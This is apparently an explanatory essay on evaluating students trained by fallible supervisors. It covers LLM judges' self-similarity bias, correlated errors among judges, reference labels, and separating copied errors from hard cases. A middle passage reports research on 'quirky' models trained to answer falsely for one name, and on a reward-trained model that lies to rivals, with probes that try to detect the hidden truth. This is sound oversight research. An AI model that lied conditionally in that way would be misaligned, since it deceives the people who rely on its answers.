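Developers increasingly have one language model mark another's answers, because written answers are slow for people to check. A judge can be biased even when it isn't marking its own work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of problem-solving across 14 subjects. The models answered in their own words, and each judge marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its answers resembled the judge's.

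As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, another company's model. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

Across all nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, because an accurate model will resemble a capable judge by being right on the same questions. To remove that part, Goel and colleagues calculated *partial correlations*, which compare only the variation in scores and similarity that differences in accuracy don't explain. These ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for every judge. Squaring them gives the share of the remaining variation in scores associated with similarity, from about 12% for the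 judge Llama-3.3-70B to 42% for three of the others.

This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of how good a model's free-form answers are, so a model could deserve part of its higher score. The researchers acknowledge that testing for causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and that nobody has a reliable way to do that.

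Shared mistakes can produce such favouritism. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. The researchers then used selected models' answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, and to underrate more accurate ones.

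This fits the formula for scoring by the supervisor's labels. A weak model shares many of the judge's mistakes and corrects few of them, so it gains more points than it loses. A model better than the judge corrects more of them, so it loses more points. The invented supervisor, which is 80% accurate, likewise underrates both 91% students, but by a smaller margin for the student that copies more of its mistakes. If a developer keeps whichever student such a judge scores highest, the judge's mistakes influence the choice even if they played no part in training.

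Panels of judges offer less protection than their size suggests. If *k* judges are equally accurate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. In up to 28% of the comparisons between systems, one system seemed significantly better until the researchers took the shared errors into account. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.39 for its panel, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2.

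All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of those unanimous mistakes were wrong answers of "contradiction", a label that was correct for only 16.5% of the items. A vote cannot remove a mistake that every judge makes and can only make it look more certain, as in the last row of the table for Students A and B.

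Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model against known correct answers, which requires some labels that did not come from the judge.

### When agreement is the goal

Sometimes a developer wants the student to agree with people. If a music service predicts which songs a listener will enjoy, no outside expert can overrule the listener. The supervisor-error set then contains only slips, such as pressing the wrong button, and a student that departs from the listener's settled taste isn't correcting anything. Scoring by the supervisor's judgement is right in this case, provided the labels come from the people whose taste matters and record their real preferences.

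That second condition can fail. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people compared unfamiliar texts and the experimenter secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of research in which people answer questions on which they have no real opinion, or make one up on the spot. In ratings of whether chatbot content is harmful, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who wants to measure taste should at least ask some people the same question twice.

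Other judgements are attempts to get a fact right. One way to identify them is to ask whether the rater would take back the verdict after learning more about the answer. Someone who approved an argument because of a striking statistic would presumably change their mind on finding out that the model had invented it, but someone who prefers short answers needn't change their mind on learning that an expert likes long ones. The evaluators in the 2024 RLHF study were trying to identify correct answers, and their pay depended on it, so their approval could be mistaken, just as a radiologist can be mistaken in saying that a heart is not enlarged.

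Most ratings of chatbot answers mix how pleasant an answer is with how accurate it is. A rater may choose an answer for its friendly tone and overlook a wrong medicine dose. If the developer asks about the two separately, the rater's choice can settle which answer is more pleasant, but an independent check is needed to determine which is more accurate.

It can be hard to say which labels are wrong when each one records only a single overall choice. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test pairs in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of the human labels to be errors. At least two of three model arbiters agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38, mainly because some were stricter than others about calling a label wrong.

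Land and Bikel also found test items with no single best answer, including pairs of nearly equivalent responses. They consider such pairs usable for training, where the noise averages out over many examples, but poor test items, because a benchmark scores answers as if every label were correct.

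## How to find the cases where the supervisor is wrong

To calculate a correction rate, we need to know which of the supervisor's labels are wrong. Medical statisticians have long had the same problem, because they often have to judge a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives advice on this in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007).

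The FDA uses the term *reference standard* for the best available method of establishing whether a patient has a condition. The method may combine several tests, but it must not use the results of the test under evaluation. Reference labels should likewise not depend on the student's answers. If the people writing the labels can see those answers, some will accept a plausible mistake, and the student will look better than it is.

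### Where reference labels come from

A panel of experts is often the easiest source to arrange. Since a vote can't remove mistakes that all the members share, a panel is most useful when they work from different evidence than the supervisor. The five radiologists could find the enlarged hearts missing from the CheXpert report labels because they looked at the images instead of the reports. When a condition has no accepted diagnostic standard, the FDA suggests that a panel may be able to develop criteria, ideally before anyone collects a specimen, so that the new test's results can't influence the criteria.

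A better test can reveal mistakes that no expert could find by rechecking the original material. A CT scan may show a tumour that a rib hides on an X-ray, and a biopsy can settle whether a shadow on a scan is cancer. For the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, doctors can combine a culture, a microscopic examination of tissue and a test for an enzyme that the bacterium makes. The FDA treats the rule for combining such results as part of the standard, because the label depends on that rule when the tests disagree.

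Not everyone gets the better test. Doctors mostly order biopsies for patients whose scans look suspicious. If the supervisor is the radiologist who read those scans, the biopsy results will expose many false alarms but few missed cancers, because patients with a missed cancer were sent home. Statisticians call this *verification bias*. The paper *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* treats adjusting for it as imperative whenever the truth is known for only some of the patients.

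Later outcomes can reveal some of the supervisor's errors. A cancer that the radiologist missed will often be diagnosed within a few years, even if nobody ordered a biopsy at the time. But a later diagnosis doesn't prove that the radiologist made a mistake, because the cancer may have been too small to see on the day of the scan or may not have existed yet. Treatment can also make a correct prediction look like a false alarm, as when a doctor predicts a heart attack and prevents it.

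Anyone can check some answers without an expert, for example by putting a solution back into an equation or running a program on test inputs. For other questions, the answer is already on record. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task in which a model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to pick the one more likely to be the man's. Language models are far better at this than people, so a panel of people would make a poor reference, but the collection records who wrote each post. Prompting the models with people's guesses as examples did not bring out their full ability.

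Checks can be faulty too, as the programming tests in SWE-bench Verified were. They also cover only some of the questions a developer cares about. A student might keep copying its supervisor's mistakes in medical advice even after it stops copying those in arithmetic, where developers can find and fix them.

### Knee pain as a reference

In a 2021 study of knee osteoarthritis, researchers at Stanford, Harvard and other American universities tried replacing experts' judgement with patients' reports of pain. Radiologists grade the disease's severity from X-rays on the five-point Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make their pain worse, or the grade may not reflect some of the damage that causes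 pain.

To separate these explanations, the team used 36,369 observations of individual knees from 4,172 patients. Each observation included an X-ray, a radiologist's grade and the patient's own pain score from a questionnaire. The team trained a neural network mainly to predict the pain score from the image, with the grade and 18 other X-ray features as secondary targets. They then tested it on 1,295 patients who were not in the training data.

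Black patients in the test group scored 10.6 points worse than the other patients on a 100-point pain scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by only 9%, to 9.7 points. Adjusting for the network's prediction instead reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The second reduction was 4.7 times as large as the first (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8).

The X-rays therefore contained signs related to pain that the grade left out, and these signs explained a good deal of the racial gap. A developer who scored the network against the radiologists' grades would have counted many of its disagreements with them as mistakes. The team compared the network with the radiologists themselves, so these results don't show how much of the omission a student trained only on their grades would have copied.

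Pain is an imperfect reference too. Two people with the same damage can feel or report different amounts of pain, and the network's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade. The network predicted pain better than the grade even within racial groups, where it would not have helped to recognise a patient's race from the image and predict more pain for Black patients. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose predicted pain was one standard deviation worse also had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

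The team could not tell which features of the knee the network was using. Their results are good evidence that the grade has a systematic fault, but they don't make pain a reliable label for individual cases. A patient with a mild grade and a high pain score may have damage that the radiologist overlooked, or a healthy knee and pain from some other cause.

### Why checking only disagreements misleads

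Reference labels are usually expensive. Collecting them only where the student and supervisor disagree saves money and targets cases where at least one of them must be wrong, but it leaves the cases where they agree unchecked. In diagnostic testing, this practice is known as *discrepant analysis* or discrepant resolution. A laboratory runs a new test and an older one on every specimen, sends the disagreements to a third test, and assumes the agreements are correct.

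On the invented test of 1,000 cases, Student A and its supervisor disagree on 150. If we check only these, we find 130 supervisor errors, all of which the student corrected, so its correction rate appears to be 100%. The true rate is 65%, because the supervisor made another 70 errors among the 850 cases where the two agree, and the student copied those.

Looking for supervisor errors only where the student and supervisor disagree misses every error the student has copied. With two possible answers, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor must be right, so its measured accuracy on the supervisor's errors would be 100% if it had corrected at least one. With more possible answers, the two can disagree and both be wrong, so the measured accuracy can fall below 100%, but the copied errors are still left out.

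| | Student A | Student B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreements with the supervisor | 150 | 210 |
| Supervisor errors found among them | 130 | 160 |
| Apparent correction rate | 100% | 100% |
| True correction rate | 65% | 80% |
| Apparent accuracy, if all agreements are right | 98% | 95% |
| True accuracy | 91% | 91% |

The method also makes Student A look three points more accurate than Student B, because copied mistakes again count as right answers.

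The FDA illustrates the problem with an example of 220 patients. A new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of them, but both are wrong on 7 of those. In the nine disagreements, the reference standard matches the new test eight times. If a laboratory corrected the older test's results in only those eight cases, the new test would appear to be right for 219 patients, or 99.5%. It is actually right for 212, or 96.4%, and it avoided only 8 of the older test's 15 mistakes. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse.

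On a two-answer task, checking only the cases where a student and its supervisor disagree is enough to calculate the student's exact gain, because the cases where they agree add nothing to the difference between their scores. Student A is right in 130 of its disagreements and wrong in 20, which accounts for its whole 11-point lead.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, notes that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased. Studies still report figures revised this way. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers followed up 62 disagreements between a new test and its comparators, could not resolve 34, and then reported that agreement on positive samples had improved to 95.3%.

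*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes a better practice. An independent laboratory retested the disagreements without knowing the original results, and the researchers reported the retest results separately, leaving their main agreement figures unchanged. This avoids the false improvement, but it still doesn't reveal shared mistakes.

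### Checking a sample of the agreements

The remedy is to check some of the agreements as well. Suppose a developer checks all 150 of Student A's disagreements and a random tenth of its 850 agreements. About 7 of those 85 agreements should be shared errors, so the developer multiplies by ten to estimate 70 in total. Adding the 130 errors that Student A corrected gives an estimated 200 supervisor errors and a correction rate of 130/200, or 65%.

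This takes 235 reference labels instead of 1,000. For Student B, a tenth of the agreements is 79 cases, which should contain about 4 shared errors. Multiplying by ten gives an estimated 40 shared errors and a correction rate of 160/200, or 80%. The two students no longer look alike, although sample counts this small can easily be off by half.

Because the developer checked every disagreement but only a tenth of the agreements, they should multiply the supervisor errors found among the agreements by ten before combining the two groups. Otherwise, Student A would appear to have corrected 130 of 137 supervisor errors, or 95%.

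Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out the estimates and their margins of error for this design. In their invented example, a new test and an imperfect reference test classify 3,000 specimens. The researchers then use a perfect test to check 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results (both positive, both negative, and the two kinds of disagreement).

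The new test's estimated *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it detects, is 95.6%. Comparing it with the imperfect reference alone would have given 90%. Discrepant analysis of the same numbers would give 98.6%, which is too high but in this case closer to the truth than 90%. As Hawkins and colleagues explain, neither shortcut is always less biased than the other, so a developer cannot correct for the error by assuming that it goes in a particular direction.

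Their design needed 800 perfect tests, while testing randomly chosen specimens would have taken about 1,450 to reach the same precision. It needed fewer because it divided the specimens into groups before sampling, and developers can do the same with a student's answers. If a supervisor tends to miss enlarged hearts, the shared mistakes will mostly be cases where both models answered "no". A developer can check more of those, as long as they divide each group's count by that group's sampling rate.

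Another model can help reviewers choose which agreements to check first. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give one model's answer to a second model and measure the probability that the second assigns to each word. Answers with lower probabilities are more likely to be wrong.

The measure of this signal is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model's surprise was a weaker signal on school maths problems, scoring 0.65 to 0.70 for the four pairs of models in the paper's selected results.

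A signal like this can help decide which cases to check first, but it can't replace reference labels. Language models often make the same mistakes, and the second model won't flag a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Checking only the flagged cases would repeat the fault of discrepant analysis with a different pair of models. The developer also needs to check a random sample of the unflagged cases.

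### Models trained to make known mistakes

Researchers can avoid the search by inventing a supervisor whose mistakes follow a rule, so that they know exactly which of its labels are wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) did this for 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. Each question had a correct label and a second label produced by a plausible but faulty rule. For film and product reviews, for example, the rule checked for words on a list of positive words, so it would label "not a great film" as positive. For additions, it accepted a sum only if the first digit was one too high.

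The researchers trained eight language models on each set of questions, making 96 "quirky" models. The training label was correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and came from the faulty rule when it contained Bob. Each model learned to give right answers for Alice and systematic errors for Bob.

Mallen and colleagues wanted to know whether the models still represented the right answer internally when they gave the wrong one. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations (the numbers its layers produce while it processes a text). They trained the probes on prompts with Alice's name, where the model was truthful, and tested them on prompts with Bob's.

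The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. This measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR) from the weak-to-strong experiments, calculated with AUROC instead of accuracy. In a harder version, the researchers trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe trained on Bob's own labels had an AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions had 0.87. The best transferred probe reached 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap.

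Another experiment tested whether untruthful answers could be flagged without any examples of them. A detector learned what the probes' outputs normally looked like on Alice's easy questions and measured how far new cases departed from that. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

These results are encouraging for finding a student's copied errors, but the quirky models' training included correct labels for the same kinds of question, under Alice's name, which an ordinary student doesn't get. A student trained only on its supervisor's labels may not have learned the right answer, and then no probe can find it. The supervised probes' results also depended on the layer. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while some on later layers tracked the answer the model was about to give.

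*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) examines why a probe can go wrong in this way. In the experiment, a language model gets a secret value, 0 or 1, in its prompt, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell the truth to an ally and give a rival the opposite value. One model, trained by reward, lied in every evaluated conversation with a rival.

Jayabahu first fitted probes only to conversations with allies, where the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always identical. The labels therefore don't determine which of the two the probe detects. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC at the model's final layer was 0.006, meaning it ranked nearly all of them backwards. When he added labelled conversations with rivals to the training data, the AUROC rose to 1.000.

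The second probe also had about twice as much training data, and it may have been reading a stored copy of the value in the prompt. But the first probe's labels were ambiguous regardless. In another test, two probes were both perfect on held-out ally conversations, where the truth and the expected answer coincide. On the same rival conversations, where they differ, one probe scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The ally scores could not be used to predict which probe would work on the rival conversations.

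The same ambiguity arises with a fallible supervisor. If the supervisor is right on every case used to train a probe, "the right answer" and "the supervisor's answer" are the same label. Distinguishing them requires at least a few reference-labelled cases that the supervisor gets wrong.

Several groups have looked for ways to do without such labels. The blog-post study also tested a method that elicits a model's own judgements without outside labels, and showed where it must fail. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, then asked a model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing because the model had no information about the preference. A label-free method can find a concept only if the concept already stands out to the model.

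Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual test datasets make unsupervised elicitation methods look too good. They built harder datasets in which some other feature stood out more than truth, the training set was unbalanced, or some questions had no well-defined answer the model could give. They tested label-free methods and methods that train on easy questions to try to improve answers to hard ones. None performed reliably on any of the three challenges, and combining methods only partly helped.

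Other researchers train models to describe activations in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites two such systems, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, but instead trains a second persona inside the model, with direct access to the model's internal states. Such descriptions could suggest where a supervisor went wrong, but someone would still have to check them against known answers.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

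Better methods will not entirely remove the need for reference labels. Li and Cai prove that two situations can look identical in unlabelled data and still require opposite choices of supervisor. Their example has two supervisors and one student, and the task is to predict a number.

Each case has three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The first supervisor answers 2*a* + *b* + *c*, and the second answers −2*a* + *b* − *c*. The student can use *a* and *b* but cannot represent *c*, so it answers 2*a* + *b* when trained on the first supervisor and −2*a* + *b* when trained on the second.

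Now suppose the right answer is either *a*/2 + *c* in every case, or exactly the opposite, −*a*/2 − *c*. The cases, both supervisors' labels and both students' answers are the same either way. A developer could collect unlimited cases and train as many students as they liked without learning which of the two is true. But the errors are very different:

| Average squared error | If the right answer is *a*/2 + *c* | If it is −*a*/2 − *c* |
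| --- | --- | --- |
| First supervisor | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of the first supervisor | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Second supervisor | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of the second supervisor | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The developer should prefer the first supervisor in one situation and the second in the other. They cannot even tell whether training helped, because the first supervisor's student is worse than its supervisor in the left-hand column and better in the right-hand one.

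Mixing the labels doesn't solve this problem. The best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 in one situation and 3/8 in the other. Using the right weight reduces the student's error to 2, while using the weight meant for the other situation gives an error of 3. An even split gives 2.25 in both. Li and Cai prove that no procedure without correct labels can have an error below 2.25 in whichever situation is worse for it.

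A single correct label would settle the matter here, because the two possible answers always have opposite signs. Real labels contain noise, so it usually takes more. For *m* supervisors and *n* randomly chosen cases with clean labels, Li and Cai show how to choose a mixture so that

expected extra error ≤ *v*(*m* − 1)/*n*,

where the extra error is the amount above that of the best mixture, and *v* is a bound on the average squared size of the labels. The number of labels needed grows with the number of supervisors and not with the complexity of the student.

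The bound is as narrow in scope as their other proofs, but the difficulty behind it is much more general. Adding any pattern to the right answers and subtracting it from the supervisors' errors leaves every label unchanged. Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when they try to estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests from how often the tests agree. According to the FDA, different statistical models can fit such data equally well but give very different estimates.

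Clean labels chosen at random can also miss the cases that matter. If a kind of case makes up a share *p* of the data, the chance that *n* random labels include none of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 50 systematic errors in the invented example are 5% of the test, so 50 random labels would miss them all about 8% of the time. If they made up only 0.5%, the chance would be 78%, and a developer would need about 600 labels to be 95% sure of including at least one. A developer who already suspects a particular weakness can do much better by labelling a few dozen cases of that kind.

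## Telling copied errors from cases that are hard for everyone

On the invented test of 1,000 cases, Student A repeats 70 of its supervisor's 200 mistakes. Reference labels identify these shared mistakes but not their cause. The cause may be *copying*, where Student A gives the wrong answers because it trained on the supervisor's labels, or *shared difficulty*, where the cases are so hard that it would have failed on them with any labels. Better labels can fix copied errors, but cases that are hard for everyone need a more capable student or more informative inputs.

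### What high agreement proves

With plain training, agreement in the experiments of Burns and colleagues was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling alike. Subtracting the supervisor's accuracy from agreement removes the cases where both are right and leaves

agreement − supervisor accuracy = shared mistakes − new mistakes,

where new mistakes are cases that the supervisor gets right and the student gets wrong.

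If agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the student repeats more of the supervisor's mistakes than it adds of its own. Student A agrees with its supervisor 85% of the time, and the supervisor is 80% accurate. The five-point difference is the student's 70 shared mistakes minus its 20 new ones. Student B's agreement is 79%, one point below the supervisor's accuracy, because it has 40 shared mistakes and 50 new ones. Low agreement doesn't rule out copying, since Student B still repeats a fifth of the supervisor's errors.

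Burns and colleagues also found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though larger models have more capacity to fit those mistakes and the researchers did not stop training early to prevent this. The trend persisted under a measure that accounts for the student's confidence. They cite a related finding that in knowledge distillation, where one model is trained to reproduce another's outputs, models have surprising trouble matching the other model's predictions even when they have enough capacity to do so.

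### From shared mistakes to copying

Student A makes 90 mistakes in all, and 70 of them are also its supervisor's. It is tempting to conclude that copying causes most of its errors. Spelled out for a single case, the argument would be:

1. The supervisor gave a wrong answer.
2. The student, after training on the supervisor's labels, gave the same wrong answer.
3. If the student had trained on reference labels instead, it would have given the right answer.
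4. Therefore, training on the supervisor's labels caused the student's mistake.

Agreement figures can establish the first two steps but provide no evidence about the third. A shared mistake may not be copied, because a student trained with perfect labels might still get wrong some of the cases its supervisor gets wrong. Some cases are harder than others, and two language models will often have similar weaknesses because they trained on similar text.

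If a student is the same size as its supervisor and had the same pretraining, the reference-trained model would be almost a duplicate of the supervisor, since both are the same kind of model trained on correct labels. It would make most of the same mistakes without being trained on the supervisor's answers, so we could attribute very few of the student's shared mistakes to copying.

The trend with size therefore has two possible explanations. Larger students may be less likely to copy their supervisors' mistakes, or fewer of the cases may be hard for them. Either would reduce agreement on the supervisor's mistakes, so the agreement plots can't distinguish between them.

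Models that never trained on each other's labels still share many mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, matching each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped beyond chance. The overlap was only slightly greater on the hardest questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because their developers used similar training data. As models improve, we should expect a supervisor and student to share more mistakes, even if the student has copied nothing.

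### Changing the training but not the cases

One way to rule out difficulty as the cause of a mistake is to compare two versions of the same student on the same test, changing only the training. Burns and colleagues came close to this when they added a confidence term to the training, which made students repeat fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. The term did not make the test cases easier, so if a student stops making a mistake when researchers add it, the case was within the student's ability, and training on the supervisor's labels probably caused the mistake.

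The comparison isn't perfect because the confidence term uses some outside information. The researchers had balanced their datasets so that about half the right answers were "yes". They therefore set the cut-off for the student's firm guesses so that exactly half of each batch were "yes". This usually made little difference, but it helped significantly in a few settings.

Burns and colleagues also tracked students during training. On the chat-preference data, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the reference labels often rose and then fell. The decline started well before the student had seen the whole dataset once, so repeated examples can't have caused it. EleutherAI likewise distinguishes imitating a supervisor's flaws from overfitting to individual data points. The later training must have caused the decline, since the test cases were no harder at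 the end of training than in the middle.

The researchers measured the damage by using the reference labels to find the best moment to stop training. Stopping there raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.05 on chat preferences and 0.15 on the language tasks. With the confidence term, stopping early raised PGR on the language tasks by only about 0.05 where the student was much larger than its supervisor. These gains are slight overestimates because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. A developer without reference labels couldn't use this method, and stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels left PGR 0.10 below its best on the language tasks.

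Shi and colleagues also suggest that strong students overfit because they are good at fitting their supervisors' wrong labels. But accuracy could also fall because the student makes new mistakes on cases that the supervisor gets right. Showing that the student was copying would require scoring it on the supervisor-error set at both points in training.

Lower agreement with the supervisor isn't necessarily an improvement, because a student that departs from its supervisor indiscriminately will lose right answers along with wrong ones. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the supervisor's labels, students matched the original labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

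### Comparing with a reference-trained model

The reference-trained model allows a more direct test of the third step in the argument, because it is the same model as the student but trained on better labels. In the invented example it scores 95%, so it makes 50 mistakes. Suppose 30 of these are on cases the supervisor also gets wrong (10 systematic errors and 20 slips), and both students fail on the same 30.

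| The supervisor's mistakes | Number | Student A also wrong | Student B also wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference-trained model right | 170 | 40 | 10 |
| Reference-trained model wrong | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| All | 200 | 70 | 40 |

Only 40 of Student A's 70 shared mistakes are now candidates for copying, and all 40 are systematic errors. Student B has ten candidates, all slips. Slips follow no pattern that a student could learn, so Student B can't have copied them and must have made ten ordinary mistakes on cases that the reference-trained model happened to get right. A shared mistake that the reference-trained model avoids is therefore evidence of copying but doesn't prove it.

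The other 30 cases are ambiguous. The student may have copied the supervisor's wrong answer to a question it would have got wrong anyway. Better labels wouldn't have helped with these cases, so whether the student copied the error may not matter much to a developer. Some may not be mistakes at all. If a reference label is wrong, the supervisor, the student and the reference-trained model could all be marked wrong for giving the right answer.

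The reference-trained model agrees with the supervisor on 81% of cases, 780 where both are right and 30 where both are wrong. The supervisor's accuracy is 80%, and the model has never seen the supervisor's labels, so agreement can exceed the supervisor's accuracy without any copying.

If a paper doesn't publish case-by-case predictions, its averages may still establish a minimum number of candidates. The reference-trained model can share a mistake with the student only where it makes one itself, so

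shared mistakes that the reference-trained model avoids ≥ shared mistakes − reference-trained model's error rate,

with each quantity expressed as a share of the whole test. For Student A, this is 7% − 5%, or at least 20 cases, half the true number. For Student B, it is 4% − 5%, which is negative and so establishes nothing.

### Results from twelve pairs of models

Goel and colleagues made this comparison with real models. They paired four supervisors of roughly one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion on 15 two-answer tasks, then scored the students on each of the four groups of test cases described earlier. They did the same with the students' training examples, which neither the supervisor nor the reference-trained model had seen.

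| Who was right | Share of test cases | Student's accuracy on test cases | Student's accuracy on its training cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 76.3% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Only the supervisor | 2.9% | 42.2% | 59.0% |
| Only the reference-trained model | 10.0% | 71.9% | 56.4% |
| Neither | 10.8% | 12.2% | 8.8% |

The size of each group follows from the models' average accuracies. The students' scores are averages over datasets and pairs, and don't account for some datasets having more cases in a group than others. Combining the two columns for the test cases gives the students an overall accuracy of 83.9%, but the actual figure was 82.5%, so any calculation that uses both columns is approximate.

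When the supervisor was wrong and the reference-trained model was right, the students answered wrongly in 28.1% of cases. There were only two possible answers, so each of these errors repeats the supervisor's. This first estimate of copying ranged from 23% to 32% across the twelve pairs. These errors occurred on about 2.8% of all test cases, while the student, the supervisor and the reference-trained model were all wrong on about 9.5%. Roughly three-quarters of the mistakes that students shared with their supervisors were therefore on cases that the student's own base model got wrong even when trained on correct labels.

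The students were more accurate when the supervisor was right, by 25 points among cases the reference-trained model got right and by 30 points among cases it got wrong. Difficulty probably accounts for part of both differences, because cases that a small supervisor gets right tend to be easier.

The training cases give better evidence that the supervisor's labels mattered. Where only the reference-trained model was right, the students failed on 43.6% of the training cases, 15.5 points more than on the test cases. Where only the supervisor was right, they did 16.8 points better on the training cases. The researchers had split the training data between supervisor and students at random, and neither comparison model had seen the students' half, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the gaps between training and test results. The obvious difference is that the students had seen the supervisor's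 label for each training case. They had learned some of those labels, both right and wrong, despite training with the confidence term.

On test cases, students that learned more from their supervisors also seem to have copied more. Averaged over the four supervisors, the results for each student model were:

| Student | Accuracy where only the supervisor was right | Failures where only the reference-trained model was right |
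| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 26% |

With only three student models, this pattern could be a coincidence. But we would expect it if some students follow their supervisors more closely than others, since a student can't tell from the labels which ones are wrong.

### Allowing for differences between training runs

Two models trained on correct labels can still give different answers. Goel and colleagues found that training on a different random half of the data changed about 10% or 11% of predictions. They think this explains much of the students' 12.2% accuracy on cases that both other models got wrong, since any change from a wrong answer on a two-answer task produces a right one.

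The same variation inflates the 28.1%. That group includes only cases that the reference-trained model got right, and some of those right answers will have been lucky. A second reference-trained model wouldn't be lucky on all the same cases, so it would get some of them wrong without having copied anything.

A change in 11% of predictions could matter here because the group contains only about 10% of the test cases. If the second model were as accurate as the first, half of the changes, or 5.5% of all cases, would turn right answers into wrong ones. In the extreme case where all of these fell in this group, the second model would fail on more than half of it. The true figure is probably much lower, but borderline cases are likely to be common in a group that the supervisor got wrong.

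To tell copied errors from hard cases, a researcher could train a second reference-trained model and test it on the same group. If it failed on 10% of the cases, about 18 points of the 28.1% could be due to copying. If it failed on 28%, the group would provide no evidence of copying.

Another solution is to compare error rates over the whole supervisor-error set, without first selecting the cases that the reference-trained model got right:

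excess error = student's error rate on the set − reference-trained model's error rate on the set

Lucky and unlucky answers should then roughly cancel out. Student A fails on 35% of the supervisor's mistakes and the reference-trained model fails on 15%, so Student A's excess error is 20 percentage points, or 40 cases. Student B's excess error is 5 points, or 10 cases, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

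Applying this to the averages from Goel and colleagues gives a much lower estimate than 28.1%. The students failed on about 59% of the cases their supervisors got wrong, and the reference-trained models failed on about 52%, an excess of 7 points. If the whole discrepancy in the students' overall accuracy came from these cases, the excess would be 14 points. Either way, the students would probably have made most of the shared mistakes even if they had been trained on correct labels.

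The excess may not be typical of other students. The confidence term discourages copying, so plain training would probably have produced a larger excess. The excess is also a net figure, so if the supervisor's labels led a student to copy some errors but taught it to avoid others, the two effects would partly cancel.

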